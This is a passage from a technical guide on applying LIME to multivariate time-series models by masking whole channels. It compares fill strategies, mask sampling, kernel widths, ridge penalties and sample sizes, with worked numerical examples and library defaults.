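| Channel's mean over the window | local_mean, global_mean | The channel's level doesn't need testing | No |
| Channel's mean over the dataset | None | An average reading is neutral | Yes, unless the constant is the mean |
| Uniform noise | random | Every value in the range is equally plausible at every step | Only with the dataset's range |
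| Values drawn from real data | background | The order of the values doesn't matter | Usually |
| Donor channel from another series | None | Recordings of this channel are interchangeable | Usually |
| Straight line between the ends | linear | Nothing important happened in between | No |
| Dominant frequencies only | fourier | The model doesn't rely on the dominant rhythm | Probably not |
| Generator conditioned on the kept channels | None | The generator has learned how the channels are related | Usually |

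One of CHAP's two mean options uses the mean of the masked segment and the other uses the mean of the whole series, so they differ only when a channel has several segments. The command reference doesn't specify whether the random option takes its minimum and maximum from the series being explained or from the whole dataset, so it's worth checking the code before using that option.

### Zeros and means

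DHIS2 advises against replacing a masked channel with zero for most time series because zero is "semantically loaded". A month with zero rainfall is a drought, while a month with no rainfall data could have had any amount of rain. Meng (2024) points out in *Advancing Explainability in Multivariate Time Series Classification through Generative Models* that a blood pressure of zero is impossible.

The meaning of zero also depends on how the user scaled the data. In raw units, it is a physical zero. If the user rescaled each channel to run from 0 to 1, zero is the channel's lowest value in the dataset. If the user subtracted each channel's mean over the dataset, zero is that mean, so the zero fill is the same as the dataset-mean fill.

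Zeros and means have a practical advantage over noise: they add no scatter to the model's outputs, because two samples with the same mask are identical. With six channels and a deterministic model, 64 calls cover every possible mask.

The "mean" option in DIANNA needs care because it takes one mean over all channels and time steps. If a window has a heart rate averaging 80 beats per minute, a temperature averaging 37 °C and a sodium level averaging 140 millimoles per litre, the fill for all three is about 86. Masking the heart rate then barely changes it, while masking the temperature raises it to 86 °C. The three weights therefore can't be used to compare the channels.

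DIANNA also accepts a user-written fill function, but the function receives only the window, not the masks, and in practice it has to return a single number for all channels. To fill each masked channel with its own dataset mean, the user can standardise each channel with its mean and standard deviation over the dataset, wrap the model in a function that converts the values back, and supply a fill function that returns 0.

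### Values and channels from real data

Filling a masked channel with values drawn from real data gives the fill a realistic level. CHAP does this by default, and the explanation package SHAP also accepts a table of background data for masking. *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) modifies the uniform-noise method of Suresh and colleagues by drawing each replacement from the values recorded for that variable.

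If the program draws each step's value separately, the fill is still jagged. For the example channel, which has a mean of 2, independent draws from the channel's own values have the right mean and standard deviation, but their average jump between consecutive steps is 2.9, compared with 3.3 for uniform noise and 0.1 for the real channel.

Taking the whole channel from another real window fixes the jumps as well. Ates, Aksar and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data*, use this fill in CoMTE, a method that looks for the smallest set of channels whose replacement would change a model's classification. It copies the replacements from a single training series, the distractor:

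$$x'=(I-A)\,x_{\text{test}}+A\,x_{\text{dist}}$$

Each row of $x_{\text{test}}$ and $x_{\text{dist}}$ is a channel, I is the identity matrix, and A is a diagonal matrix. A channel's diagonal entry in A is 1 if the channel comes from the distractor and 0 if it keeps its values from $x_{\text{test}}$, the reverse of a LIME mask.

The program picks several candidate distractors from the training series that the model correctly assigns to the class the user wants to switch to, choosing those most similar to the series being explained. For each candidate, it searches for a small set of channels to replace with the distractor's channels so that the probability of that class reaches 0.95. With one distractor, some replacement always changes the classification, because replacing every channel gives the distractor itself.

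Ates and colleagues monitored supercomputers, with hundreds of channels per series. In one case, their model had detected a memory leak, and replacing two channels that counted memory allocations changed its classification to "healthy". They preferred real replacement series to synthetic ones because the hardware limits both the values of such counters and how fast they can change, and a recording from the same system stays within those limits.

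Replacing a masked channel with the same channel from another recording keeps that channel realistic, but the altered window as a whole may not be. A heart rate from one patient and a blood pressure from another are both real, yet the combination may be impossible. Taking all the masked channels in a sample from the same recording at least keeps those channels consistent with one another.

To use this fill with LIME, the program can pick a new donor at random from the training data for each sample. The weights then reflect a comparison between the window and the training data in general. Choosing donors as in CoMTE would narrow that comparison to similar windows from another class. Random donors are probably the best default for whole-channel masks because they need no extra model and preserve the channel's typical level, its smoothness and any yes-or-no values.

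### Lines and rhythms

Linear interpolation suits time segments better than whole channels. *CoLaX* fills masked segments this way to avoid sudden breaks in the series. When the whole channel is masked, there are no neighbouring values to connect, so the program can at best draw a line from the channel's first value to its last. For the example channel, which starts and ends at 0, that line would be zero throughout.

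Frequency-based fills, such as the one in *LIMESegment* or CHAP's fourier option, keep the rhythm that dominates the series and remove the rest. This makes sense if the model detects brief events against a regular background. If the model uses the rhythm, for instance to estimate a heart rate from an electrical recording, the masked channel still contains the information the mask was supposed to remove, so the channel's weight will be too small.

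### The off-distribution objection

If a fill makes the window unlike the training data, the score may change because the channel's information is gone or because the window is unusual. The regression cannot separate these two effects.

Meng gives a formal definition of the problem:

$$\sup_{x}\,\bigl|p_{\text{train}}(x)-p_{\text{test}}(x)\bigr|>\epsilon$$

$p_{\text{train}}$ is the probability distribution of the training data, $p_{\text{test}}$ is the distribution of the data used to explain the model, and ε is a threshold. The expression on the left is the largest gap between the two distributions. Estimating either distribution for windows of 1,200 numbers is rarely feasible, so the definition is of little use as a test. Looking at the altered data isn't a reliable test either because, as Meng notes, people find it harder to recognise strange inputs in time series than in images.

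Tonekaboni and colleagues' first objection to simple fills is that a fill can be unrealistic for a particular person even when it is ordinary for the population. They give the example of replacing a patient's heart rate with the population mean, which may be very unlikely for someone of that age. A newborn's heart normally beats about twice as fast as an adult's, so an adult average in a newborn's record would look like an emergency. The model's response would then make heart rate look more important than it was.

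Tonekaboni and colleagues' second complaint is that uniform noise varies too much. They applied the method of Suresh and colleagues, one value at a time, to artificial data with three channels, in which a spike in one particular channel changed the correct label. The importance scores for all three channels looked random. They attributed this to the variance of the noise.

This second complaint matters less for whole-channel LIME, because the regression averages over many altered windows. More samples don't help with the first complaint, because the average is still wrong if the model responds consistently to strange inputs.

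The problem is worse when channels depend on each other by definition. For example, a model's channels might include the median and the 75th percentile of the same data. Ates and colleagues point out that random values can put the 75th percentile below the median, which can't happen in real data.

Sometimes the model's outputs reveal the problem. Disease counts can't be negative, so when a forecasting model returns negative counts for altered inputs, CHAP displays a warning and sets them to zero. It also drops outputs that are infinite or not numbers, and DHIS2 advises distrusting the explanation if there are many of either. Classifiers rarely give such a signal, because a softmax output is between 0 and 1 for any input, and a classifier can assign a high probability to a class even when the input is noise.

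Random noise is still a suitable replacement when an engineer wants to know what a model will do if a faulty sensor produces random readings.

### Conditional fills

One option is to train a generator to fill the masked part of a window with plausible values based on the rest of the window. Tonekaboni and colleagues replace the newest value of a variable with a sample from a network that predicts it from the past values of all the variables. With medical data, this makes the replacement specific to the patient, so a newborn is given a heart rate typical of newborns.

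Leung and colleagues extend this from one time step to several. They also explain that masking a single value removes little information because neighbouring values of the same channel are usually similar. Masking the whole channel avoids this problem, but it also removes the past values that these generators need. A generator for channel masks has to work from the other channels instead, and has to handle every combination of them. With six channels, there are 62 ways to keep some and mask the others.

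A more basic problem is that a good generator can restore the masked information. Suppose channel 2 is an exact copy of channel 1, and the model uses only channel 1. The model returns 0.90 when channel 1's values are correct and 0.30 on average when they aren't. If channel 1 is masked but channel 2 isn't, a conditional generator can restore channel 1 perfectly by copying channel 2.

| Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Score with noise | Score with a conditional fill |
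|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Masked | Kept | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Kept | Masked | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Masked | Masked | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the four masks are equally common and count equally, the noise gives channel 1 a weight of 0.60 and channel 2 a weight of 0, which matches what the model uses. The conditional fill gives both channels a weight of 0.30, even though the model ignores channel 2. A model that could use either channel would get the same weights with this fill.

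Whether this is a mistake depends on the question. Channel 2 does contain the information behind the prediction, so a doctor asking what in the patient's record supports the prediction might accept equal weights. An engineer asking which sensor's loss would change the model's prediction needs the weights obtained by masking with noise. Real channels are seldom exact copies, but the same effect occurs to a lesser degree whenever they are correlated.

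It is also hard to tell how good a generator is. Meng trained one by hiding random stretches of time and adding a second network that tried to distinguish the completed series from real ones. *Explaining time series classifiers through meaningful perturbation and optimisation* describes the same approach, which comes from image analysis. Meng treated higher classification accuracy on the altered series as a sign that the replacements were realistic. But accuracy also stays high if the generator restores the information the classifier needs, so a high score may partly reflect this leak.

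A conditional fill also requires enough training data to fit the generator, and the generator's errors affect the weights. Generating the fill can take little compute. Leung and colleagues used a recurrent network with a single layer of 50 units and averaged the model's output over three draws, because more draws made little difference.

### Partial masking

A simpler way to keep the altered inputs close to the original is to change less of the window at a time. *TIMING*, the gradient-based method that masks segments, keeps some of the original values while it scales the others toward zero, so the inputs stay closer to the original than if it scaled everything down at once.

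With channel masks, the closest equivalent is to replace only one or two channels per sample. This produces fewer impossible combinations, but each replaced channel is as unrealistic as before. If uniform noise makes a heart rate jump by 57 beats per minute between readings, leaving five other channels intact doesn't make the jump more plausible. Replacing few channels also makes it harder to detect that the model uses channels that duplicate each other.

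The user could instead replace only some time steps of the channel, as in the alternative reading of Feng and Chaspari's text, but this would give the channel a smaller weight. If fresh noise replaces scattered time steps, the channel alternates between real and random values, which may be a stranger input than a channel made entirely of noise.

### Training the model on masked inputs

The last option is to change the model instead of the fill. If the training data include masked windows, such windows are no longer unfamiliar to the model. Cheng, Xing and colleagues (2025) do this with transformers, a type of neural network, in *Unifying Prediction and Explanation in Time-Series Transformers via Shapley-based Pretraining*. During a first round of training, they set random channels, time steps or combinations of the two to zero. The model learns to predict the right class from what remains,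 and to give similar predictions for different altered versions of the same series.

The method did little harm to predictive performance. On four binary classification tasks, it raised the AUC of a basic transformer by 0.009 to 0.027. For a stronger model on the same tasks, the change in AUC ranged from −0.003 to +0.004. Cheng and colleagues attribute the improvements mainly to the additional training, so the AUC gains aren't evidence that the explanations are better.

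The fill has to be the same in training and in the explanation, because a model trained with zeros in place of missing channels may still respond unpredictably to uniform noise. In standardised data, zero is also each channel's mean, so the model can't distinguish a missing channel from one with average readings throughout unless it receives the mask as an extra input.

Retraining a large model can take too many resources, as Meng notes, and the altered series may lower its accuracy on real ones. Often retraining isn't possible. For example, CHAP's forecasting models are developed and maintained outside the platform, according to DHIS2's *Modeling internals*, and CHAP's LIME command uses them unchanged.

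Retraining, even when possible, produces a different model. Training it to predict well with channels missing encourages it to use several channels where the old model may have used one. LIME's weights then describe the retrained model and can't explain a prediction the old one already made.

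## Drawing the masks, weighting the samples and fitting the ridge model

Once the user has chosen a unit to mask and a fill to replace it, the rest of LIME is ordinary regression, and most of its behaviour can be derived by hand. The channel weights still depend on which masks the program draws, how much each sample counts in the fit and how strong the ridge penalty is.

### Coin flips or a random number of channels

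*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023), a paper on why LIME's results vary between runs, reports that for images LIME flips a fair coin for each entry of the mask. For text, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) reports that LIME first draws the number of words to remove, uniformly from one to the number of distinct words in the document.

Feng and Chaspari also draw the number first, in their Algorithm 1. If that number is uniform on 1 to 6, the two schemes produce very different samples for a six-channel window:

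| Channels kept | Coin flips | Number drawn first |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 9.4% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 23.4% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 23.4% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 9.4% | 16.7% |
| 0 | 1.6% | 16.7% |

With coin flips, the program keeps each channel half the time, and the mask entries are independent. With the number drawn first, the probabilities for a channel c and another channel c′ are

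$$P(z_c=1)=\frac{5+4+3+2+1+0}{6\times 6}=\frac{5}{12},\qquad P(z_c=z_{c'}=1)=\frac{2}{9}$$

$$\mathrm{corr}(z_c,z_{c'})=\frac{2/9-(5/12)^2}{(5/12)(7/12)}=0.2$$

The correlation is positive because a mask that keeps one channel is likely to keep many. The regression can still separate the channels, but the standard errors are about 8% larger than with coin flips for the same number of samples. With hundreds of channels, the correlation approaches 1/3 and the standard errors are about 22% larger.

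In exchange, choosing how many channels to replace before choosing which ones produces more masks that replace only one channel. With 100 channels, this method produces such a mask in one of every hundred samples, while flipping a coin for each channel would almost never produce one.

DIANNA's LIME program sets its mask generator to keep only 10% of the values. According to a comment in the code, this setting doesn't belong in LIME and needs updating. With six channels, 10% is less than one channel, but the generator always leaves at least one intact, so each whole-channel mask keeps exactly one. The model then receives a window that is five-sixths fill. These masks show a channel's effect almost on its own, which may differ a lot from its effect in the real window.

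### Running all 64 masks

With six channels, the program can skip the random draws and run all 64 masks, repeating each with fresh fills:

```
for each of the 64 masks:
    repeat 15 times (once if the mask keeps every channel):
        fill the replaced channels with fresh values
        record the model's score
    average the scores for this mask
fit the regression to the 64 averages
```

This takes 63 × 15 + 1 = 946 model calls, about as many as a typical LIME run. Each channel is present in exactly half the masks, and no two mask entries are correlated. The result doesn't depend on which masks were drawn, so the only randomness left is in the fills. If the model is deterministic, repeated scores for the same mask differ only because of the fills, so their spread also measures how much of the scatter comes from the fills.

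The number of possible masks doubles with every channel. Ten channels have 1,024 masks, which is manageable even with a few fills each, but twenty have over a million. For windows with more channels, the simplest choice is to draw masks at random, using a fair coin flip to keep or replace each channel. The program can pair each random mask with its opposite, which keeps exactly the channels the first one replaced, so that every channel is still present in exactly half the samples.

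### The closeness kernel

The *kernel* is the function that turns a sample's distance from the original into its weight in the fit. Mardaoui and Garreau describe the one in LIME's text program, which measures the cosine distance between a mask and the all-ones mask of the original, multiplies it by 100 and uses a width of 25. The cosine between the all-ones mask and a mask that keeps k of C channels is $k/(\sqrt{C}\sqrt{k})=\sqrt{k/C}$, so

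$$d=100\left(1-\sqrt{k/C}\right),\qquad \pi=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \sigma=25$$

The formula in the original LIME paper has no 2 in the denominator, so a width of 25 in the code corresponds to about 35 in the paper's formula.

For six channels, the weights are:

| Channels kept | Distance d | Sample weight π |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 18.4 | 0.76 |
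| 3 | 29.3 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 42.3 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 59.2 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.0003 |

This kernel gives some samples so little weight that the model calls made for them have almost no effect on the fit. If the program first draws the number of channels to replace, a third of its samples keep one channel or none, and together those samples supply about 2% of the total weight.

Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the kernel width. They find the default unsatisfactory in many respects, because changing the width can change the coefficients and even their signs. In one review, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 10 and a positive one above 20 (the default on this scale is 25).

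Other programs have very different defaults. For tables of data, the LIME package's documentation gives a width of 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, with straight-line distance. For masks of six channels, these settings would give weights from 0.86 with one channel replaced to 0.41 with all six replaced. Captum, an explanation library for neural networks built with PyTorch, uses cosine distance with a width of 1 and doesn't multiply the distance by 100. A sample at a cosine distance of 1 still gets a weight of 0.61, so close samples get only a little more weight than distant ones.

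For whole-channel masks, equal sample weights are a reasonable default. They are easy to report and avoid the need for a kernel width, which is hard to choose well. A user who prefers a kernel can refit the ridge model with two or three widths, using the same outputs from the time-series model.

### Fitting the surrogate

Write $y_i$ for the score of sample i, $z_i$ for its mask and $\pi_i$ for its sample weight. The ridge regression chooses the constant b and the channel weights w that minimise

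$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i\,(y_i-b-w\cdot z_i)^2+\lambda\sum_{c=1}^{C}w_c^2$$

λ is the strength of the penalty. It applies to the channel weights but not to the constant, or *intercept*. The solution is

$$\hat w=\left(\tilde Z^{\top}\Pi\tilde Z+\lambda I\right)^{-1}\tilde Z^{\top}\Pi\,\tilde y,\qquad \hat b=\bar y-\hat w\cdot\bar z$$

Here $\bar y$ and $\bar z$ are the sample-weighted averages of the scores and the masks. $\tilde y$ and $\tilde Z$ are the scores and masks after subtracting those averages, with one row per sample. Π is a diagonal matrix of the sample weights, and I is the identity matrix.

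For example, a model with three channels might give a mask the score $0.2+0.3z_1+0.1z_2+0.2z_1z_3$. The last term is an interaction, because channel 3 matters only if channel 1 is intact. For now, the eight masks have equal weight and λ is zero.

| Mask | Score | Surrogate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 | +0.05 |
| 1 0 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 0 1 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
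| 0 0 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| 1 1 0 | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| 1 0 1 | 0.70 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| 0 1 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| 1 1 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | +0.05 |

When every mask appears once, each channel weight is the average score with the channel kept minus the average score with it replaced. For channel 1, this is 0.65 − 0.25 = 0.40. Channels 2 and 3 both get 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. The average score is 0.45 and each mask entry averages 0.5, so the intercept is 0.45 − (0.40 + 0.10 + 0.10)/2 = 0.15.

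The squared differences between the scores and the surrogate's predictions add up to 0.02, and those between the scores and their average add up to 0.38, so the surrogate's R² is 1 − 0.02/0.38 = 0.947. The remaining 5% of the variation is the part of the interaction that a sum of separate channel effects can't reproduce. More samples wouldn't reduce it, because the fit already includes every mask.

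Tan and colleagues write LIME's surrogate without an intercept. In the example, this would change the weights to 0.475, 0.175 and 0.175, because the regression would have to spread the model's baseline score over the channels. Penalising the intercept causes a smaller error of the same kind.

The solution is also linear in the scores. If two models are explained with the same masks and sample weights, the weights for their sum are the sums of their individual weights, as Mardaoui and Garreau point out for LIME without a penalty. In a classifier with two classes, the probabilities sum to one, so the weights for one class are the negatives of those for the other. To explain the gap between the scores of two classes out of many, the user can subtract one class's weights from the other's.

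### Distances used as weights and other slips

The same three-channel model gets different weights when the masks or sample weights change. All rows in this table have no penalty.

| Samples in the fit | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight masks, equal weights | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All eight masks, kernel with width 25 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| All eight masks, distances used as weights | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
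| All masks except the original, equal weights | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Number of replaced channels drawn first, equal weights | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Masks that keep one channel, plus the original | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The kernel raises the weight of channel 3 because it gives larger sample weights to masks close to the original, where channel 1 is usually intact and so channel 3 matters. If the program uses the distances themselves as sample weights, masks far from the original get the larger weights. Channel 3 then gets only 0.05, a third of what it gets with the kernel, because channel 1 is missing from most of the heavily weighted samples.

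This error is easy to make and produces no warning. The LIME package's fitting function, `explain_instance_with_data`, takes distances and converts them to weights with the kernel. The fitting function of `sklearn.linear_model.Ridge` takes weights and uses whatever numbers it receives. A user who switches from LIME's function to scikit-learn's has to apply the kernel first. The reverse mistake does less damage. If someone passes similarities between 0 and 1 to the LIME function with a width of 25, the kernel turns all of them into weights above 0.999, so the fit treats all samples almost equally.

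Read literally, Algorithm 1 gives only the original a weight of 0, which is usually a smaller problem. If a coin flip decides whether to keep each of six channels, about one sample in 64 keeps them all, so the fit still includes the real prediction. But if the program always replaces at least one channel, no other sample has the original's mask, and the surrogate has to extrapolate to the prediction it is meant to explain. In the three-channel example with equal weights, it would predict 0.70 instead of 0.80.

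The original sample is essential when every other mask keeps exactly one channel, as DIANNA's whole-channel masks do for six channels. The entries in each of those masks add up to one, so raising every channel weight by 0.1 and lowering the intercept by 0.1 wouldn't change the surrogate's predictions for them. Only the original sample lets the data determine the overall level of the weights, and any interactions between channels distort that level. This is why channel 2 gets a weight of 0.20 in the last row of the table, although replacing it lowers the model's score by exactly 0.10 whatever else is masked.

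The LIME package also selects channels before the final fit unless the user turns this off with the documented option "none", which keeps them all. With six channels, there is no reason to drop any.

### When the penalty takes over

If the masks are balanced and all samples have weight 1, the penalty multiplies every channel weight by the same factor:

$$\hat w_c=\frac{N}{N+4\lambda}\,\hat w_c^{\,(0)}$$

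$\hat w_c^{\,(0)}$ is the weight with no penalty. The 4 comes from the variance of a mask entry, which is 1/4 when the entry is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The LIME package uses ridge regression with λ = 1 by default. With the eight masks of the example, the factor is 8/12, so the weights fall from 0.40, 0.10 and 0.10 to 0.27, 0.07 and 0.07. With 1,000 samples, the factor is 0.996, so the penalty hardly changes the weights.

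Anyone who enumerates the masks and fits their averages should therefore set λ to zero or close to it. With 64 averages and λ = 1, the weights would be 6% too small, however many fills went into each average. Sixty-four averages are more than enough to determine six weights without a penalty. A penalty is useful when there are more channels than samples, as there may be with an embedding.

Xplique, another explanation toolkit, uses a ridge penalty of 2 by default, while Captum uses the lasso with a penalty of 0.01. With balanced masks and nearly equal sample weights, this lasso moves every channel weight 0.04 closer to zero and sets any weight smaller than 0.04 to exactly zero. Drawing more samples doesn't reduce this effect, as it would with ridge regression, because scikit-learn's lasso averages the squared errors while its ridge regression adds them up. If the score is a probability and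 a channel changes it by three percentage points, Captum's default will usually give that channel a weight of zero.

When samples have unequal weights, the penalty competes with the total of those weights instead of the number of samples. For 1,000 coin-flip masks of six channels and the kernel in the table above, the total is about 500, which still leaves the penalty negligible. Much narrower kernels cause trouble. Tan and colleagues write the kernel as

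$$\pi=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\text{number of units replaced}}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

With σ = 0.25, replacing a single unit gives a sample weight of $e^{-16}$, or about $10^{-7}$. For an image with 20 patches, half of them replaced, the weight is about $10^{-70}$. The squared-error term of the ridge objective then barely depends on the channel weights, so the objective is lowest when they are close to zero.

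The results also become unstable. With 1,000 coin-flip masks of six channels, each channel is the only one replaced in about 16 samples, and all other altered samples have far smaller weights. A channel's penalised weight is then approximately the effect of replacing it, times the number of samples in which it alone was replaced, times $10^{-7}$. An effect of 0.40 therefore gives a penalised weight of less than a millionth. A channel replaced alone 20 times gets twice the penalised weight of an equally important channel replaced alone 10 times, so chance can decide the ranking.

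Tan and colleagues explained predictions for 100 ImageNet photographs and compared the 20 highest-ranked patches between runs with different random seeds. At σ = 0.25, the overlap (patches in both lists divided by patches in either) was only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 samples. Removing the sample weights made LIME clearly more stable. Removing the penalty helped less, because a regression is unstable even without a penalty when almost every sample has a weight near zero.

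Their remedy is to draw the masks according to the kernel. The program keeps each unit with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$ and weights all samples equally. With enough samples, this gives the same answer as LIME if the user rescales the penalty to match. For σ = 1, the probability is 0.73, so a six-channel mask replaces between one and two channels on average. This is a good way to stay close to the original without wasting model calls on samples that would get little weight.

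The paper overstates how often the problem occurs in practice. Tan and colleagues call 0.25 LIME's default width for images, but the LIME documentation combines it with cosine distance. With that distance, an image with half its patches replaced gets a weight of 0.50, not $10^{-70}$. Mardaoui and Garreau consider the default penalty negligible for LIME's text program, because the program uses 5,000 samples for a few dozen words.

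Tan and colleagues' formula is also hard to reconcile with their report that the method gives stable explanations at σ = 0.25 with 200 to 400 samples. At that width, the formula keeps each patch with probability 0.9999999, so all 400 samples would almost certainly be copies of the original. Their experiments may have scaled the distance differently.

A kernel can still make the penalty dominate for some channels and not others, especially if the program measures distance between windows instead of masks, as DIANNA and Captum do. Algorithm 1's similarity function also compares windows. Suppose a window has a sodium channel constant at 140 and a potassium channel constant at 4, and the fill is zero. Replacing potassium hardly changes the window's direction as a vector, so the cosine distance from the original is almost zero and the altered window gets a sample weight of nearly 1. Replacing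 sodium gives a sample weight of about 0.0005. With the ×100 scaling, a width of 25, λ = 1 and 1,000 coin-flip masks, the penalty leaves potassium's channel weight almost unchanged and cuts sodium's to less than a fifth of its proper size. This difference in shrinkage doesn't depend on the model. Measuring distance between masks avoids the problem, and standardising the channels at least reduces it.

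Xplique's documentation warns that an unsuitable kernel width can push all similarities close to zero. The quickest check is to print the sum of the sample weights before fitting. If the sum isn't much larger than four times the ridge penalty λ, the penalty is noticeably affecting the explanation.

### How many samples are enough

Theory guarantees that LIME's weights settle down as the number of samples grows, but the guarantees are too loose to tell anyone how many to use. According to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), the number needed grows at most as

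$$\frac{d^7\,e^{4/\nu^2}}{\epsilon^2}$$

Here d is the number of units, ε is the error the user will accept, and ν is the kernel width before the multiplication by 100. At the default ν = 0.25, the exponential alone is about $6\times10^{27}$. In practice, far fewer samples are enough. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times with 5,000 samples on a review with 35 distinct words, and the coefficients stayed close to their theoretical values for unlimited samples.

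The standard error, about $2s/\sqrt N$, is more useful. The formula follows because a channel weight, with balanced masks and equal sample weights, is the difference between two averages, each over N/2 samples whose scores scatter around the surrogate with standard deviation s:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat w_c)\approx\frac{s^2}{N/2}+\frac{s^2}{N/2}=\frac{4s^2}{N} $$

To use this, run a pilot of 200 or so samples and estimate s from the differences between the scores and the surrogate. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, give the estimate

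$$\hat s^2=\frac{\sum_i \pi_i\,(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{N-p}$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the surrogate's prediction and p is the number of fitted coefficients. With six channels and an intercept, p is 7.

If s is 0.10, the user needs 4 × 0.10²/0.01² = 400 samples for a standard error of 0.01. Telling two channels apart takes more samples, because both weights are uncertain. The user needs about 32s²/Δ² samples for a difference Δ between two weights to be twice its standard error. With the same s, a difference of 0.05 requires 128 samples and a difference of 0.02 requires 800. When the weights are very close, reporting a tie is often more sensible than running thousands of extra model calls.

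If s is 0.10, the LIME package's default of 5,000 samples for tables gives a standard error of 0.003, and its default of 1,000 for images gives 0.006. Captum's default of 25 samples gives 0.04. Captum also doesn't add the original window to the sample, so with six channels there is a two-in-three chance that none of the 25 masks keeps every channel.

The scatter s has two sources, random fills and interactions that the surrogate can't fit. When the program runs every mask equally often, only the fills contribute to the standard error, because the misfit is the same on every run. The eight-mask example has no random fills, so repeating the calculation would give the same weights, even though the formula would give each weight a standard error of 0.05.

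The standard error is harder to calculate with a kernel. Visani and colleagues derive a formula for weighted ridge regression, but it holds only if each sample's error variance is inversely proportional to its weight. LIME bases the weights on closeness, which doesn't guarantee this relationship. Fitting the model separately to ten batches of samples and comparing the coefficients doesn't require that assumption.

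*S-LIME* (2021) uses a hypothesis test to determine automatically how many altered samples it needs for a stable explanation. This is most useful when there are many channels or the model is slow. With six channels, running all 64 masks several times is simpler.

### Regressing on masks or on values

DIANNA's LIME program gives the regression the altered values themselves instead of the masks. This changes what the coefficients mean. If the fill is a fixed number and the channel has a constant value, then

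$$\text{coefficient}=\frac{\text{effect of switching the channel off}}{\text{observed value}-\text{fill}}$$

where the effect is the fall in the score when the fill replaces the channel. The coefficient is the change in score per unit of the channel's own scale.

The division can produce strange results. In the earlier example, DIANNA's mean option replaces a window's heart rate of 80, temperature of 37 and sodium level of 140 each with about 86. Suppose replacing any one of these channels lowers the score by 0.10.

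| Channel | Observed value − fill | Coefficient on the mask | Coefficient on the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | −6 | 0.10 | −0.017 |
| Temperature | −49 | 0.10 | −0.002 |
| Sodium | 54 | 0.10 | +0.002 |

The three channels matter equally, but heart rate's coefficient is more than eight times as large as the others, only because its value is close to the fill. The signs also differ, because two of the values are below the fill and one is above it. A reader who ranked the channels by coefficient size would conclude that heart rate drove the prediction.

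The issue is older than LIME. In *Factorial Designs at Two Levels*, a statistics lecture, Rocke analyses an experiment on the yield of a chemical process at two temperatures 20 degrees apart. The temperature coefficient is 23, 11.5 or 1.15, depending on whether the coding makes one unit equal to 20 degrees, 10 degrees or 1 degree. The standard error changes in proportion, so the evidence that temperature matters is equally strong under all three codings. A reader who knows the unit can interpret any of these coefficients, but comparing coefficients between variables with different units is meaningless.

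The choice of units matters more with a ridge penalty, because the penalty depends on the size of the coefficient. A channel measured in small units has large values, so it needs only a small coefficient and is penalized only slightly. Measuring the same channel in larger units would make the penalty shrink its estimated effect more.

DIANNA fits a separate coefficient for every channel at every time step. When a mask replaces a whole channel, all its time steps change together, so the regression can't separate their effects on the score. The ridge penalty divides the effect among the steps in proportion to how far each value is from the fill. With whole-channel masks alone, the map would peak wherever the recorded channel peaks, even if the model responds only to a different part of the window. DIANNA's time-step masks add some information about timing but don't remove this tendency.

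Regressing on the values is useful when the fill is random, because the values record whether each draw was high or low and the masks do not. The coefficients can then show whether the score rises or falls as the channel's level increases. The regression should use the masks if the goal is to find out which channels mattered in this window. If only value coefficients from a fixed fill are available, multiplying each coefficient by the observed value minus the fill and summing the products over a channel's time steps approximately recovers the effect of switching that channel off.

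## What a channel weight measures

A *channel weight* is the model's average output with the channel kept minus its average output with the channel replaced, provided that there are many samples, the masks are balanced and independent, the samples are weighted equally and the ridge penalty is negligible. The eight-mask example showed this for one model, but it holds for any model because it follows from the arithmetic of the regression.

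### The average output for a mask

Averaging the model's scores over the random fills gives one number per mask:

$$v(z)=\mathbb E_u\bigl[f(X_{z,u})\bigr]$$

Here $X_{z,u}$ is the window with its original values in the channels that mask z keeps and the fill u in the others. If z keeps every channel, v(z) is the prediction the user wants to explain. If z replaces every channel, v(z) is the model's average score for a window that contains only fill.

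Averaging the model's outputs over different fills can give a different result from running the model on the average fill. Consider the earlier model that returns 1 only if a channel exceeds 8. If the mask replaces that channel with a single value drawn uniformly between 0 and 10 and repeated across the channel, v is 0.2, although the model returns 0 for the average fill of 5.

### How the regression produces an average

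When the mask entries are independent, the regression can work out each channel's weight separately:

$$w_c=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(v(z),z_c)}{\mathrm{Var}(z_c)}=\frac{\tfrac14\bigl(\mathbb E[v\mid z_c=1]-\mathbb E[v\mid z_c=0]\bigr)}{\tfrac14}=\mathbb E[v\mid z_c=1]-\mathbb E[v\mid z_c=0]$$

Every mask that keeps channel c has a partner that replaces c and is otherwise identical. Subtracting partner from partner turns the difference of averages into an average of differences:

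$$w_c=\frac{1}{2^{C-1}}\sum_{S\not\ni c}\bigl[v(S\cup\{c\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

S is a set of other channels that stay intact, and v(S) means v evaluated at the mask that keeps exactly those channels. Each of the $2^{C-1}$ such sets counts equally.

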